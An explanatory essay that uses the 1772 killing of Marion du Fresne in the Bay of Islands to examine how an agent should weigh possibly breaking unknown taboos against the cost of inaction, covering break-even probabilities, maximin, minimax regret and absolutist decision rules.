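# Acting under uncertainty about another agent's norms: taboos, unintended disaster and the cost of inaction

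## An agent with unknown rules: the problem and its terms

Acting under uncertainty about another agent's norms means deciding what to do without knowing the other agent's rules. Travellers and traders have always faced this problem, and so, more speculatively, do people who wonder whether to send radio messages to other stars. An act that looks harmless to the agent performing it may break a prohibition that the other side takes very seriously. Holding back has disadvantages too, and sometimes it gives offence because the other side expected an act. In this report, the newcomer is the agent that must decide whether to act without knowing the other's rules, and the norm-holder is the agent or group that holds those rules.

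### The Bay of Islands, 1772

In June 1772 Māori in northern New Zealand killed the French explorer Marc-Joseph Marion du Fresne and about two dozen of his men. Marion had left Mauritius the previous October with two ships, the *Mascarin* and the *Marquis de Castries*, to take a Tahitian named Ahutoru home and to look for a southern continent. Ahutoru died of smallpox early in the voyage. By the time the ships anchored in the Bay of Islands on 4 May, they had sick men aboard and damaged masts, and had lost several anchors. The French also had a Tahitian word list, which made communication with Māori possible, according to *Marion du Fresne, Marc Joseph* (Dunmore, 1990).

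The Waitangi Tribunal, a New Zealand commission that inquires into Māori claims against the Crown, gives a detailed modern account in its report *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti The Declaration and the Treaty* (2014). The French set up a hospital camp on the island of Moturua and a second camp on the mainland, where they meant to fell trees for masts. Trade was brisk, and through May the French thought relations were excellent. In early June they caught a man trying to steal a cutlass and held him in irons. After night-time thefts near the masting camp, they burned a village they found empty and tied up an elderly chief to make him confess. Marion freed the chief as soon as he heard.

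On 7 June Marion went fishing in a cove near the main settlement of Te Kauri, a chief of Te Hikutū, one of the hapū (kin groups) of the Ngāpuhi people. Some of Te Kauri's relations had drowned, and their bodies had washed up on the beach where the French pulled in their net. The next morning Māori invited Marion to a hilltop ceremony, gave him presents and put a crown of feathers on his head. On 12 June Te Kauri came to take him fishing. A local man on board warned Marion that Te Kauri would kill him. Marion did not believe it and went with 15 men, without his usual armed guard, and none of them came back. The following morning Māori killed 11 of a party of 12 woodcutters.

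The French killed far more people in reprisal. On 14 June they stormed the fortified village on Moturua without losing a man. The Tribunal estimates that 250 to 300 people died there, many of them drowned below the cliffs. About a week later the French killed about 25 more people on the same island. They burned more villages before sailing on 13 July.

The sources differ slightly on the death toll. Dunmore gives 25 French dead and an estimated 250 Māori casualties. NZHistory's *Marion du Fresne arrives in the Bay of Islands*, a government history page, also gives 25 French dead, with "up to 250" Māori killed. The French deaths in the Tribunal's narrative add up to 27 (Marion, his 15 companions and 11 woodcutters), which matches the memorial plaque at the site. The French officer Jean Roux, in a journal extract printed in Auckland University Press' *Towards a Treaty*, estimated that about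 450 men had defended the fortress and that only two large canoe-loads escaped, which would make the Māori toll higher. On any of these figures, roughly ten Māori died for each Frenchman, and most of the dead on Moturua belonged to Ngāti Pou, a different group from Te Kauri's.

### Why it happened

The best-known explanation is that Marion broke tapu, the Māori system of sacred restriction. Fish from that cove might have fed on the drowned men, so catching them was wrong. Eating them was worse, because in the historian Anne Salmond's reading it came close to eating the dead. The Tribunal concludes that this breach "seems" to have been the key factor.

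The evidence for it is decent but late. Augustus Earle, a traveller who published his account in 1832, heard from a man he calls George that Māori had begged the French not to draw their net on a sacred beach. A longer version, from a Ngāpuhi informant of the nineteenth-century collector John White, was printed in the magazine Te Ao Hou in 1965 as *The First Pakehas to Visit The Bay of Islands*. It agrees with Earle that the French drew their net over Māori protests, and according to this version the beach was restricted because drowned men had washed up there. The two accounts were recorded separately, which strengthens the evidence, though both may go back to a single tradition. NZHistory attributes the restriction instead to people scraping the bones of the dead in that bay before laying them to rest. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the French fished where they should not have.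 The reason the place was tapu is less certain, and it is less certain still that fishing there got them killed.

White's informant gives a more complicated account than the one usually drawn from him. In his version, Ngāti Pou, the group living alongside the French, were frightened that Te Kauri's people would hold them responsible for the breach. Some Māori then took clothes from the French as recompense for the breach. The French took this for theft and tied up two Ngāti Pou chiefs who happened to be on board and did not know why. The killing followed once Ngāti Pou learnt that Marion had ordered this. Afterwards Te Hikutū attacked Ngāti Pou anyway, over the original breach. If this is right, each side was punishing the other under rules that the other did not know it had broken.

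The insults to chiefs are therefore a serious rival explanation or, more likely, part of the same one. They are also better documented, because French officers recorded some of them in their journals at the time and had little reason to invent provocations by their own side. According to the Tribunal, the man held in irons swore revenge, and the elderly chief needed it to restore his standing. We can only infer how much these grievances influenced the people who planned the attack.

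Dunmore thinks the five-week visit, with no clear sign that the French would leave, probably strained the district economically and culturally. The Tribunal mentions 200 extra people to feed. This explanation is reasonable, but it is the historians' inference, and neither work cites testimony for it. It also explains why people would want the French gone better than it explains the timing.

Local politics may also have played a part. Ngāpuhi groups were contesting the rights of Ngāti Pou and Ngare Raumati in that part of the bay, and Māori repeatedly asked the French to help attack Te Kauri. The rivalry is well established, but the idea that someone steered Marion into giving offence is conjecture. Historians also disagree about the feathered crown. Kathleen Shawcross took it for an honour, while Salmond thought it was either a provocation by Te Kauri's enemies or a ritual prelude to the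 killing. Nuki Aldridge, a claimant witness before the Tribunal, cited as a further factor the memory of the shootings during James Cook's visit in 1769 and of the man whom the French captain de Surville carried off the same year.

Dunmore concludes that the reasons "may never be known", because Ngāpuhi overran the local Ngare Raumati a few years later and no clear account survived. He still thinks it likely that the French transgressed somehow, probably on several occasions, until people felt they had gone too far. That seems about right. The sources also disagree about who did the killing. NZHistory's *Events In History* names Ngāti Pou, Dunmore's remarks suggest it was Ngare Raumati, and the Tribunal says Ngāti Pou and Te Hikutū acted together.

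### Four things Marion did not know

Marion was ignorant of at least four different things, and each requires a different kind of evidence, so it is too coarse to say only that he did not know the rules.

One unknown is whether a norm-holder is present at all. The French could see that people lived in the bay, but they repeatedly failed to recognise who had authority where. Sailors moved into huts that villagers had left, and officers took a canoe that they wrongly thought abandoned. On one historian's account, Te Kauri held authority over Moturua, and the Ngāti Pou the French met there were living on the island with his permission. The French could therefore deal with the people they met without dealing with those who held authority.

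A visitor may also not know what the rules are. A beach doesn't show that drowned men washed up on it, and the restriction may have been quite new, because the Tribunal says that the area was, "or soon became", extremely tapu. A visitor who had fished there without trouble the week before would have learnt little from that about whether fishing was still allowed.

A newcomer may also be unsure whether the norm-holder will notice a breach. In Marion's case, Ngāti Pou companions were standing beside him near Te Kauri's village and saw what he did. In other settings this is the main uncertainty, and an agent may know it is breaking a rule but still expect to go unseen. Rima Edwards, another Tribunal witness, said punishment for breaking tapu could come in either the physical or the spiritual realm. Someone who believed this would not have felt safe merely because nobody was watching.

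The last part of the problem is the response. Marion was confident that people who had shown him such affection, and whom he had not harmed, could not want to hurt him. He based this on five weeks of mostly friendly trade, in which he had seen how Māori treated a guest in good standing but learned very little about how they treated someone who had desecrated their dead.

The four combine by multiplication. Probability is a number between 0 and 1 that says how likely something is; for a one-off event with no track record it can only express a degree of belief. Reading the upright bar as "given that", and taking every later factor as also assuming the earlier ones:

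P(severe response to a breach) = P(holder present) × P(act forbidden | present) × P(breach noticed | forbidden) × P(severe response | noticed)

If each of the four factors were one half, the product would be one sixteenth, so a newcomer can be quite unsure about every factor and still face a modest overall risk. It can also be nearly certain of three factors, so that the risk depends almost entirely on the fourth. This was roughly Marion's situation once the net touched the sand. The formula covers only acts that someone forbids; failing to do what someone requires needs a separate calculation.

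### Norms, taboos and obligations

A norm is a standard of behaviour that its holders expect others to follow and are inclined to enforce. Enforcement is part of the definition because people have many expectations that they would do nothing to defend. Edward Durie, a former chairperson of the Waitangi Tribunal, used a similar test when he argued that Māori norms amounted to law. Under his test, a social norm counts as legal if applying or neglecting it provokes a predictable response. "Predictable" has to mean predictable to insiders, since the French could not predict the response at all.

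A sanction is the norm-holder's response to a violation, and it need not be violent. The Tribunal explains utu, often translated as "revenge", as reciprocity in pursuit of balance. It lists force, taking possessions and appealing to the gods among the ways of achieving it. If White's informant was right about the clothes, a fairly mild sanction had already begun and the French failed to recognise it as one.

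An obligation is a norm that requires an act, so omitting the act violates it. In the Tribunal's reconstruction, Te Kauri was obliged to avenge the desecration, because otherwise his relations' spirits would have haunted him and the gods would have condemned him. Marion's safety therefore depended on what Te Kauri was obliged to do.

A taboo is a prohibition whose holders respond severely to a breach and refuse to trade it for other goods. A fine for mooring in the wrong place, by contrast, is a price that a rich visitor may choose to pay.

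The English word comes from Polynesia, where Cook heard it in Tonga in 1777, and anthropologists have used it more broadly than that definition does. Franz Steiner, in lectures published after his death as *Taboo* (1956), objected to colleagues who split the Polynesian idea into "holy" and "unclean", a European division. He argued that taboos locate a society's fears in particular places, people and acts by marking them as dangerous, and that the way people behave around them shows what the society values. Mary Douglas, who had learnt from Steiner at Oxford, argued in *Purity and Danger* (1966) that such rules protect a system of classification. She thought people find things polluting when they fall across its categories, as dirt is matter out of place. Her most famous example was the forbidden animals of Leviticus, though she later gave up parts of that reading. Salmond's explanation of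 the cove still partly resembles Douglas's argument, because fish that have eaten the dead are no longer simply food.

Tapu only partly overlaps with taboo in the narrow sense. The theologian Māori Marsden, whom the Tribunal quotes, described a tapu thing as one dedicated to a deity and so withdrawn from common use. Rites or contact with cooked food could remove this condition, and people could place a restriction on trees or fish and later lift it. An outsider who had learnt last year's restrictions might therefore not know the current ones.

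### Opaque norms and their neighbours

A norm is opaque when a newcomer cannot work out its content from statements, shared culture or shared interests. Whether the tapu on the beach was opaque to Marion depends on a disputed fact. Vincent O'Malley and John Hutton, historians who gave evidence to the Tribunal, cite an early account of repeated warnings, and Aldridge was sure that Marion understood them. Salmond held that he "almost certainly" never realised what he had done. Earle left it open, blaming "ignorance or obstinacy". If someone told Marion plainly and he understood, the rule was no longer opaque and he knowingly broke it, but it stayed opaque if he only heard agitated people shouting in a language of which he had a word list. The Tribunal treats the question as moot. The answer matters for how others should judge Marion, and the dispute also shows that stating a rule helps only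 a newcomer who can understand the statement.

Opaque norms are easy to confuse with known rules that are hard to apply. When Marion's officers took the canoe that they thought abandoned, they presumably knew that one should not take other people's boats, but they misjudged whether this one had an owner. De Surville, by contrast, knew all the relevant facts about his ship's yawl but not the local rule. In December 1769 the yawl came loose in a storm and beached, and local Māori dragged it away, as their custom entitled them to do. De Surville called this theft, seized a man and burned houses.

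An unknown taboo can bring disaster on someone who has never heard of it, much as an uncharted reef can wreck a ship. But norms also differ from physical hazards because the people who hold them can answer questions, give warnings, make allowances or hold a grudge against later visitors from the same country. Māori in the north remembered the French for decades as "the tribe of Marion". A newcomer therefore has more ways of avoiding disaster than a navigator in uncharted water, but also more ways of causing one, since an awkward question or a show of caution may itself give offence.

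Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right, which is different from doubt about what another agent forbids. A captain may feel sure that netting fish for sick sailors is morally innocent but not know whether the people ashore prohibit it, or he may know exactly what they prohibit but doubt whether he ought to comply. The two kinds of doubt are related, because learning that a beach holds someone's dead gives most people a moral reason to leave it alone. But Marion could not have worked out which beach that was from even a perfect theory of ethics.

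### The water landing

In a simpler case than Marion's, a ship's crew is running short of water. They can see a stream on an unfamiliar shore, and smoke shows that people live there. The crew shares no language with them. The inhabitants may not mind strangers landing, or they may forbid it and respond with anything from shouting to an attack. The crew can row ashore, or stay aboard and hope to find water further on.

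The smoke almost certainly means that a norm-holder is present, and a boat crossing open water in daylight is unlikely to go unnoticed. The newcomer doesn't know what the rule is or how the norm-holder will respond. Against this risk, the newcomer has to weigh the cost of inaction, which is what the newcomer or others lose if the newcomer holds back. In this case, that is a few days of thirst at best and the death of the crew at worst.

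To weigh one side against the other, decision theorists usually start from expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A bet that wins 10 coins or loses 4 on a fair toss has an expected value of 3 coins, which is half of 10 minus half of 4. No single toss yields 3 coins. That is the average over many tosses, which is partly why some people distrust expected value for a decision that comes only once.

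That distrust is stronger when an outcome is irreversible, meaning that no later act can undo it. A crew that lands and meets anger can apologise, row away and use what it has learnt at the next bay, but only if it survives the landing. Dying of thirst offshore is also irreversible, so irreversibility does not automatically favour staying in the boat.

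## Weighing a possible violation against the cost of holding back

The crew offshore can land for water or stay aboard. Suppose that the inhabitants either allow strangers to land or forbid it, and let p be the crew's probability that they forbid it. If the crew lands, it gains B if landing is allowed and loses L if it is forbidden. If the crew stays aboard, it loses C either way. All three amounts measure how much the crew cares about each outcome on a single scale, which is a substantial assumption because it puts thirst and death on the same scale.

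### The break-even probability

The expected values of the two options are:

Landing: (1 − p) × B − p × L

Staying: −C

Landing is better when (1 − p) × B − p × L is greater than −C. Moving the terms that contain p to one side turns this into B + C > p × (B + L), so the crew should land when

p < (B + C) / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which landing and staying offshore have equal expected value. The numerator, B + C, is what the crew loses by staying away from a shore where it would have been welcome. The denominator is the difference in value between a landing that goes well and one that goes badly.

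A crew with a week's water left might have B = 10, L = 300 and C = 5. The break-even probability is then 15/310, or 4.8%, so the crew should land only if it is more than 95% sure that the inhabitants don't mind. If the casks run nearly dry with no other stream in sight, C rises to 200 and the break-even probability rises to 210/310, or 67.7%, even though the crew has learnt nothing new about the inhabitants. It should then land even if it thinks there is a 60% chance that they forbid it.

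If C reaches L, the break-even probability is 100% and the crew should land whatever it believes about the rule. If the crew loses nothing by waiting, the break-even probability is still 3.2%, because the water is worth something to the crew.

L is an average loss, because a forbidden landing can end in several ways. Of the four unknowns in Marion's case, p covers whether a norm-holder is present and what the rule is, and L covers the chances of being noticed and of a severe response. If an attack (a loss of 610) and slipping away unseen with the water (a gain of 10) are equally likely, L is 300.

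The result also depends on whose losses the crew counts. A captain who foresaw ten deaths ashore for each one aboard, as in the Bay of Islands, and weighted them all equally would have to raise L from 300 to about 3,300. The break-even probability would then drop from 4.8% to under 0.5%, and in the desperate case from 67.7% to 6.3%. Changing whose deaths count can therefore matter more than a good deal of new evidence about the rule.

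### Deciding without a probability

The crew may have no sensible way to estimate p, because it has never met these people or anyone like them. A made-up number would give a false impression of knowledge. Maximin and minimax regret don't require p. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret measures how far each option's outcome falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage originally suggested minimax regret without endorsing it, according to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012).

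With C = 200 the two rules disagree:

| Option | Landing allowed | Landing forbidden | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | +10 | −300 | −300 | 100 |
| Stay aboard | −200 | −200 | −200 | 210 |

Under maximin the crew stays, because its worst outcome is −200 if it stays and −300 if it lands. Under minimax regret it lands, because landing on a forbidden shore leaves it 100 worse off than staying would have, while staying off a friendly shore leaves it 210 worse off than landing would have. The 210 does not affect maximin, which compares only the worst outcome of each option. With C = 5, the largest regrets are 295 for landing and 15 for staying, so the crew stays under both rules.

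A crew that uses either rule instead of estimating p still acts as if it had settled on a value for p. Under maximin, the crew in this example lands only if C is greater than L, which is also the break-even formula's answer for p = 1, when the crew is certain that landing is forbidden. Under minimax regret, it lands when L − C is smaller than B + C, here when C is above 145. This is equivalent to the formula's answer for p = 1/2.

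Maximin keeps the crew aboard, which limits their loss to 200 whatever the rule ashore turns out to be. That is attractive if 200 means misery and 300 means that nobody gets home. The objection is that maximin ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is and how little staying improves on it. If staying meant a loss of 299, maximin would still recommend it to avoid a possible 300, even if only one shore in a million were closed to strangers. The recommendation also depends heavily on which outcomes the crew lists. Once somebody points out that thirst may kill them all too, the two worst outcomes are equal and maximin no longer favors either option.

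The same difficulty arises in automated planning. Regan and Boutilier study software that must plan for a user whose preferences it only partly knows, a position close to the newcomer's, and they find that maximin leads to conservative plans. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) similarly argue in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that plans built for the worst case can do badly in most of the situations that might arise.

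Minimax regret takes account of losses on both sides. It also guarantees, as Regan and Boutilier note for their planner, that no alternative can beat the chosen plan by more than the plan's largest regret. For the crew, landing can therefore never prove more than 100 worse than staying. If the crew may draw lots, it can limit its expected regret to about 68 under either rule by landing with a probability of 67.7%. This probability equals the break-even probability because both come from balancing B + C against L − C.

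A well-known oddity of the rule, however, is that an option nobody would take can change the choice between the others. Suppose that rivals across the strait give water to strangers whom the people ashore turn away, but rob the ones they would have welcomed. Going to the rivals yields −50 if landing is forbidden and −290 if it is allowed. The crew won't go, because the largest regret of going is 300. But the option raises the best available result when landing is forbidden from −200 to −50, so the largest regret of landing rises from 100 to 250. The largest regret of staying aboard is still 210, so the crew now stays aboard instead of landing.

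Defenders of minimax regret can answer that regret is a comparison with the available options, so adding options should be able to change it. That is coherent, but it is hard to see why a crew dying of thirst should care. The hidden 50% is a more practical objection. A crew that believes most peoples let strangers drink, but can't say how many, knows something relevant to the choice, and minimax regret discards it.

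### Ranges of probability

Such a crew might put p somewhere between 1% and 20%. With C = 5, the break-even probability of 4.8% falls inside that range. At 1%, landing is worth 6.9 and beats staying by 11.9, while at 20% it is worth −52 and loses to staying by 47. The crew therefore can't use expected value to decide without narrowing the range. It could take the midpoint, 10.5%, and stay aboard, but it gave a range because it had no grounds for a single number.

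With C = 200, every value from 1% to 20% lies below the break-even point of 67.7%, so landing is better across the whole range. A vague estimate of p is a problem only when the range includes the break-even point, which for this range happens whenever C is below 52. So it often makes sense to work out the break-even probability first and then judge only whether p is above or below it, which is easier than estimating p itself.

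If the range extends to both sides of the point, the crew can apply maximin or minimax regret to the expected values across it. With C = 5, both rules favour staying. With C = 40, they disagree again. The expected value of landing could be as low as −52, while staying has a certain value of −40, so maximin favours staying. The largest regret is 12 for landing and about 47 for staying, so minimax regret favours landing. Using the range makes both rules less extreme because it excludes p = 100%, but it doesn't settle which rule to use.

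### Rules nobody has thought of

Even with a range, the crew may be asking about the wrong rule. It may consider whether strangers are allowed to land, but never whether anyone is allowed to carry iron past that stream or draw water there before noon. A list of possibilities therefore needs a catch-all entry for whatever the crew has failed to imagine, and it's unclear what probability or loss to assign to that entry.

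DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that under some conditions this makes comparison impossible. He addresses people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. The possibilities they can conceive of are coarse descriptions, each covering a great many possible worlds, and the catch-all covers the rest. The value of each described possibility depends on details the description leaves out, and the evidence doesn't settle how likely those details are. He represents this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of the single one used in ordinary decision theory. One option then counts as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If neither option passes that test and they aren't exactly equal, they are incomparable, and he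 recommends suspending judgement between them.

The argument depends on the set being very wide, and DiGiovanni gives reasons to think it is. The possibilities that occur to people are a biased sample, since people think more of the benefits when they are eager to act and more of the dangers when they are afraid. On a ship, thirst would bias the crew toward landing and old stories about massacres would bias them against it, and nobody aboard could say how strong either bias was. A list that covers every case doesn't help much, because its entries are vague. "Allowed" and "forbidden" cover every shore, but the penalty for doing something "forbidden" could be anything from a scolding to the death of the whole crew.

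DiGiovanni's worked example is research on keeping AI systems under human control. He supposes that it might lower the probability of a permanent AI takeover by two percentage points or raise it by one. He says he invented these figures, since his point is that nothing determines what they should be.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill took the opposing view in 2021, in a passage DiGiovanni quotes. They accept that probabilities may be imprecise but doubt that any reasonable set of probability distributions would be wide enough to undermine the case for trying to improve the far future. The dispute is over which distributions are reasonable enough to include, and there is no agreed test. Including every distribution that isn't contradictory would leave hardly any two options in life comparable, but anyone who uses a narrower set has to justify what they leave out. One could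 instead average the distributions into one, but DiGiovanni replies that this brings back the arbitrary precision the set was meant to avoid. One might also hope that unimagined reasons for and against landing cancel out, an idea that comes up again with agents nobody has ever observed.

A crew that suspends judgement must still either land or not. DiGiovanni's conclusion covers only reasons drawn from the impartial good, so a captain could still land because he owes it to his men. DiGiovanni also grants that people can usually be precise enough to act in local decisions. The water landing looks like such a decision, because most of what matters to the crew will happen within a few days and a few miles. With C = 200, the break-even probability also leaves a good deal of room for rules the crew has not imagined. DiGiovanni's argument is much harder to dismiss where an act could affect relations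 with the norm-holder for centuries.

### Treating a taboo as infinitely costly

A newcomer who takes seriously the holders' refusal to trade a taboo against other goods may conclude that L is infinite, or at least that no amount of thirst could outweigh a breach. If L is infinite, the break-even probability is zero for any finite B and C, so the crew may land only if it is certain that landing is allowed. Since the crew will never be certain, this rule would always forbid landing.

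Staying aboard could also violate a norm. The ship may be anchored over a burial ground, or the people ashore may take offence at strangers who lie in their bay for days without greeting them. (The next section covers norms that require an act.) Since every option has some chance of violating a norm, every option has an infinite expected loss, and expected value can't be used to rank them. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) describes the same problem for moral duties, where an act that is almost certainly fine comes out as bad as one that is certainly wrong. If fulfilling a duty also counts as infinitely good, the calculation includes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

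A tidier version drops the infinite numbers and puts the considerations in strict order, which philosophers call lexical priority. The crew first compares the options by their chance of breaking a taboo, and considers thirst only to break ties. If landing carries a 1.1% chance of a breach and staying carries 1.0%, the crew stays and dies of thirst. Exact ties almost never occur, so B and C almost never matter. The decision rests on the difference between two small probabilities, which is what a newcomer is worst at estimating.

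It is doubtful anyway that the holders' refusal to trade a taboo against other things makes L infinite. Their refusal shows how they decide, and the harm their response does to the newcomer is finite, though it may be terrible. Taboo systems also often include ways to repair a violation, such as the rites that lifted tapu.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers have debated the same problem for absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on killing the innocent whatever the benefits. They ask what the ban implies for an act that only might kill an innocent person. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three possible answers and rejects them all. The first is to forbid any act with a chance above zero of breaking the ban, which would rule out nearly everything. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to break it, but then the ban hardly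 ever applies, because hardly anything is certain. The third is to forbid acts whose chance of breaking the ban is above a set threshold.

The best-known objection to the threshold comes from Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In Tarsney's retelling of their case, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. His moral theory requires him to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing people who endanger others innocently, and he can't tell whether each skier is a deliberate attacker or innocent.

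Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier is then right, whether or not the marksman shoots the other. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so shooting both is wrong. The crew would face the same problem at two neighbouring streams.

One reply is to apply the threshold to the combined risk of a person's whole series of acts. Huemer objects that this rule would prohibit nearly any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, they will almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials. If we instead add up the risk for each juror separately, a juror who took a small risk in an earlier trial must demand stronger proof in the next one, which seems absurd.

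In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) look to the purpose of the ban for an answer. If it protects each individual's right to object to certain treatment, each skier can object only to the risk to himself, which is 9% no matter how many others the marksman shoots.

Huemer thinks that threshold views of this individual kind give wrong answers in other cases. In his example, the threshold is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant or by destroying one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, along with its million inhabitants. No inhabitant of those cities faces a risk above 10%, so the rule allows the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the man. The individual reply also seems to suit taboos badly because a taboo usually belongs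 to a group. A crew that risks a breach at ten places along one people's coast exposes the same people to the risk every time.

Tarsney defends a threshold using stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. On a fair coin toss, a ticket that pays $2 for tails dominates one that pays $1 for heads, even though the heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. Tarsney imagines a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a match. The match is worth 20 to him and painting 5, while keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If the chance that he promised is 50% or more, painting dominates. At 49% it doesn't, because the match has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has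 only a 49% chance. The threshold follows from a very weak principle of rationality, so nobody has to pick it arbitrarily.

This works less well for the crew. The 50% figure relies on treating the fulfilment of a duty as infinitely good, but a crew that stays off a forbidden beach has only avoided a wrong and is still thirsty. Staying away can never reach the +10 that landing might, so it dominates only if landing is certainly forbidden. Tarsney adds in a note that the double assumption is unnecessary if the agent is also uncertain enough about the background value of its options, and that the threshold can then fall arbitrarily close to zero. So for taboos the method could support almost any threshold, depending on how uncertain the crew is about that background value. Tarsney also concedes that 50% looks far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person.

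In the case of the two skiers, he proposes judging each choice on its own and letting the verdict on the pair follow from those judgments. He admits that this has a drawback, since a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet may do so only if he could also have shot them separately.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach identifies which absolutist theories the objection defeats. He proves that a theory that judges each act only by its own risks, without regard to the alternatives, cannot meet all four of his conditions: give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that are not certain to break the ban, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. Theories that compare an act with its alternatives can meet all four, though they need unorthodox decision rules. One such theory might forbid any act that fails to minimise wrongdoing among those available. For the crew,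 that seems to lead back to choosing the lower chance of a breach, however severe the thirst. In an earlier defence of absolutism, *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that orthodox expected utility theory is enough to answer the critics.

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, suggest capping the total value of trivial goods, which keeps much of the appeal of absolute bans without treating a violation as infinitely bad. Suppose that no cargo, however large, can be worth more than 100 to the crew, that a breach is worth −300, and that waiting is worth 0. Then no cargo justifies a breach that is sure to happen, but a large enough cargo justifies a risk of up to 25%.

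Huemer's own solution is simpler. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, then a violation with probability p has the weight p × W. The break-even formula already treats L this way. This seems the better approach for a newcomer. When breaking a taboo has an enormous L, only the smallest risks of breaking it are acceptable under the formula, but thirst can still justify taking those.

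The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the value of L that someone's caution implies. A crew with B = 10 and C = 200 that refuses to land at a 1% risk must put L above 20,990, about a hundred times the cost of staying. The crew may be willing to defend that figure, particularly if it expects reprisals against people ashore, but it should know that its refusal implies a loss that large.

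### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Finite losses cause similar trouble once they are large enough. With B = 10 and C = 5, a loss of one billion puts the break-even probability at about one in 67 million. Nobody aboard could tell whether the chance of a response that bad is above or below that, so anyone who wanted to keep the crew offshore would only need to describe a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks someone into handing over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that the stranger is very unlikely to deliver.

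One response is to disregard probabilities below some cut-off. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this discounting and notes that it would also make absolute prohibitions workable, because a believer could then ignore very small chances of breaking them. But the result depends on how the newcomer groups the possibilities. A hundred thousand possible taboos at one in ten million each all fall below a cut-off of one in a million, yet together they could amount to a 1% chance of breaking one. A newcomer who would ignore each taboo separately may therefore have to stay aboard when considering them together.

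Another response is to put a ceiling on L. The crew has a natural one, since the landing can hardly do more than kill everyone on the ship and everyone within reach on the shore. That loss is dreadful but not astronomical, and the crew can weigh it against the chance of landing in such a place, which is small but not absurdly small. A ceiling helps much less when an actor's mistake could harm everyone alive, because the ceiling is then far higher.

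It's also reasonable to find more extreme claims less likely. But this removes the problem only if the probability falls faster than the claimed loss grows, which isn't guaranteed.

### Repeated exposure

A newcomer rarely acts only once. Suppose a crew does 100 things among a people it doesn't understand, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking some rule. The chance of breaking no rules is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the crew would have to keep the risk of each act to about 1 in 2,000. Marion's men spent five weeks in the bay, so they had many chances to break a rule.

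Now suppose that the crew does the same thing a hundred times, such as filling casks at one stream, and that a fixed rule either allows it or forbids it. The chance of at least one breach is 1% after the first visit and still 1% after the hundredth, but if the act is forbidden, the crew has committed a hundred breaches. The expected number of breaches is therefore one, the same as for a hundred different acts. The two patterns are equally bad on average if the losses from each breach simply add up, but the hundred different acts are about sixty times as dangerous if the first breach brings the whole disaster.

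The probability can also go above 63%. If exactly one of a hundred beaches is forbidden and the crew lands on all of them, each landing carries a 1% risk, but a breach is certain. Without knowing how the risks of a hundred such acts depend on one another, we can say only that the probability of at least one breach is between 1% and 100%.

According to Rigter and colleagues, a planner that treats a fixed unknown as though it could change at every step can calculate a worst case that combines bad luck from situations that could never occur together. This makes the worst case too severe and may make the plan too cautious. A crew that treated every trip to the stream as a new 1% risk would be making this mistake, and might stop drawing water that had been allowed all along.

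Repeating the same act still carries some risk. If the inhabitants notice only one breach in ten, 22 visits to a forbidden stream bring the chance of discovery to about 90%. The overall chance of a noticed breach then rises from 0.1% after one visit towards 1%, the chance that the stream is forbidden at all. Rules can also change between visits, as tapu did, and if somebody drowns nearby, the next trip may count as a new act even though it looks the same.

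Repeated risks are the hardest case for defenders of thresholds. Lee-Stronach imagines a society that every week takes a permissible risk of condemning a child to torture. Each week's risk is below the threshold, but the cumulative risk eventually exceeds it, so the theory appears to permit each week's act but prohibit the series. Expected value reasoning avoids this contradiction because it counts each act's share of the expected loss.

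Maximising expected value can still lead to uncomfortable choices. Suppose a crew gains B = 10 from each permitted landing, loses L = 300 from a breach and loses C = 5 each time it stays aboard. It visits a hundred unfamiliar shores, each with an independent 1% chance that landing is forbidden, and the first breach ends the voyage. Always landing has an expected value of about +437, against −500 for always staying aboard. Expected value therefore favours landing every time, even though the voyage will more likely than not end in a breach. If the crew is unwilling to accept that risk, it may have set L too low, since 300 is only thirty times the value of a successful landing. If it is still unwilling after setting L carefully, it cares about avoiding disaster in a way that expected value doesn't capture.

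## When doing nothing also carries a risk

In the calculations so far, a crew that stays aboard loses only C. That fits a common intuition that a stranger who doesn't know the rules should do nothing. The argument for this has three premises: norms are mostly prohibitions, norm-holders don't punish omissions, and they permit whatever is already going on. If all three hold, an agent that does nothing can't break a norm.

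### The case for keeping still

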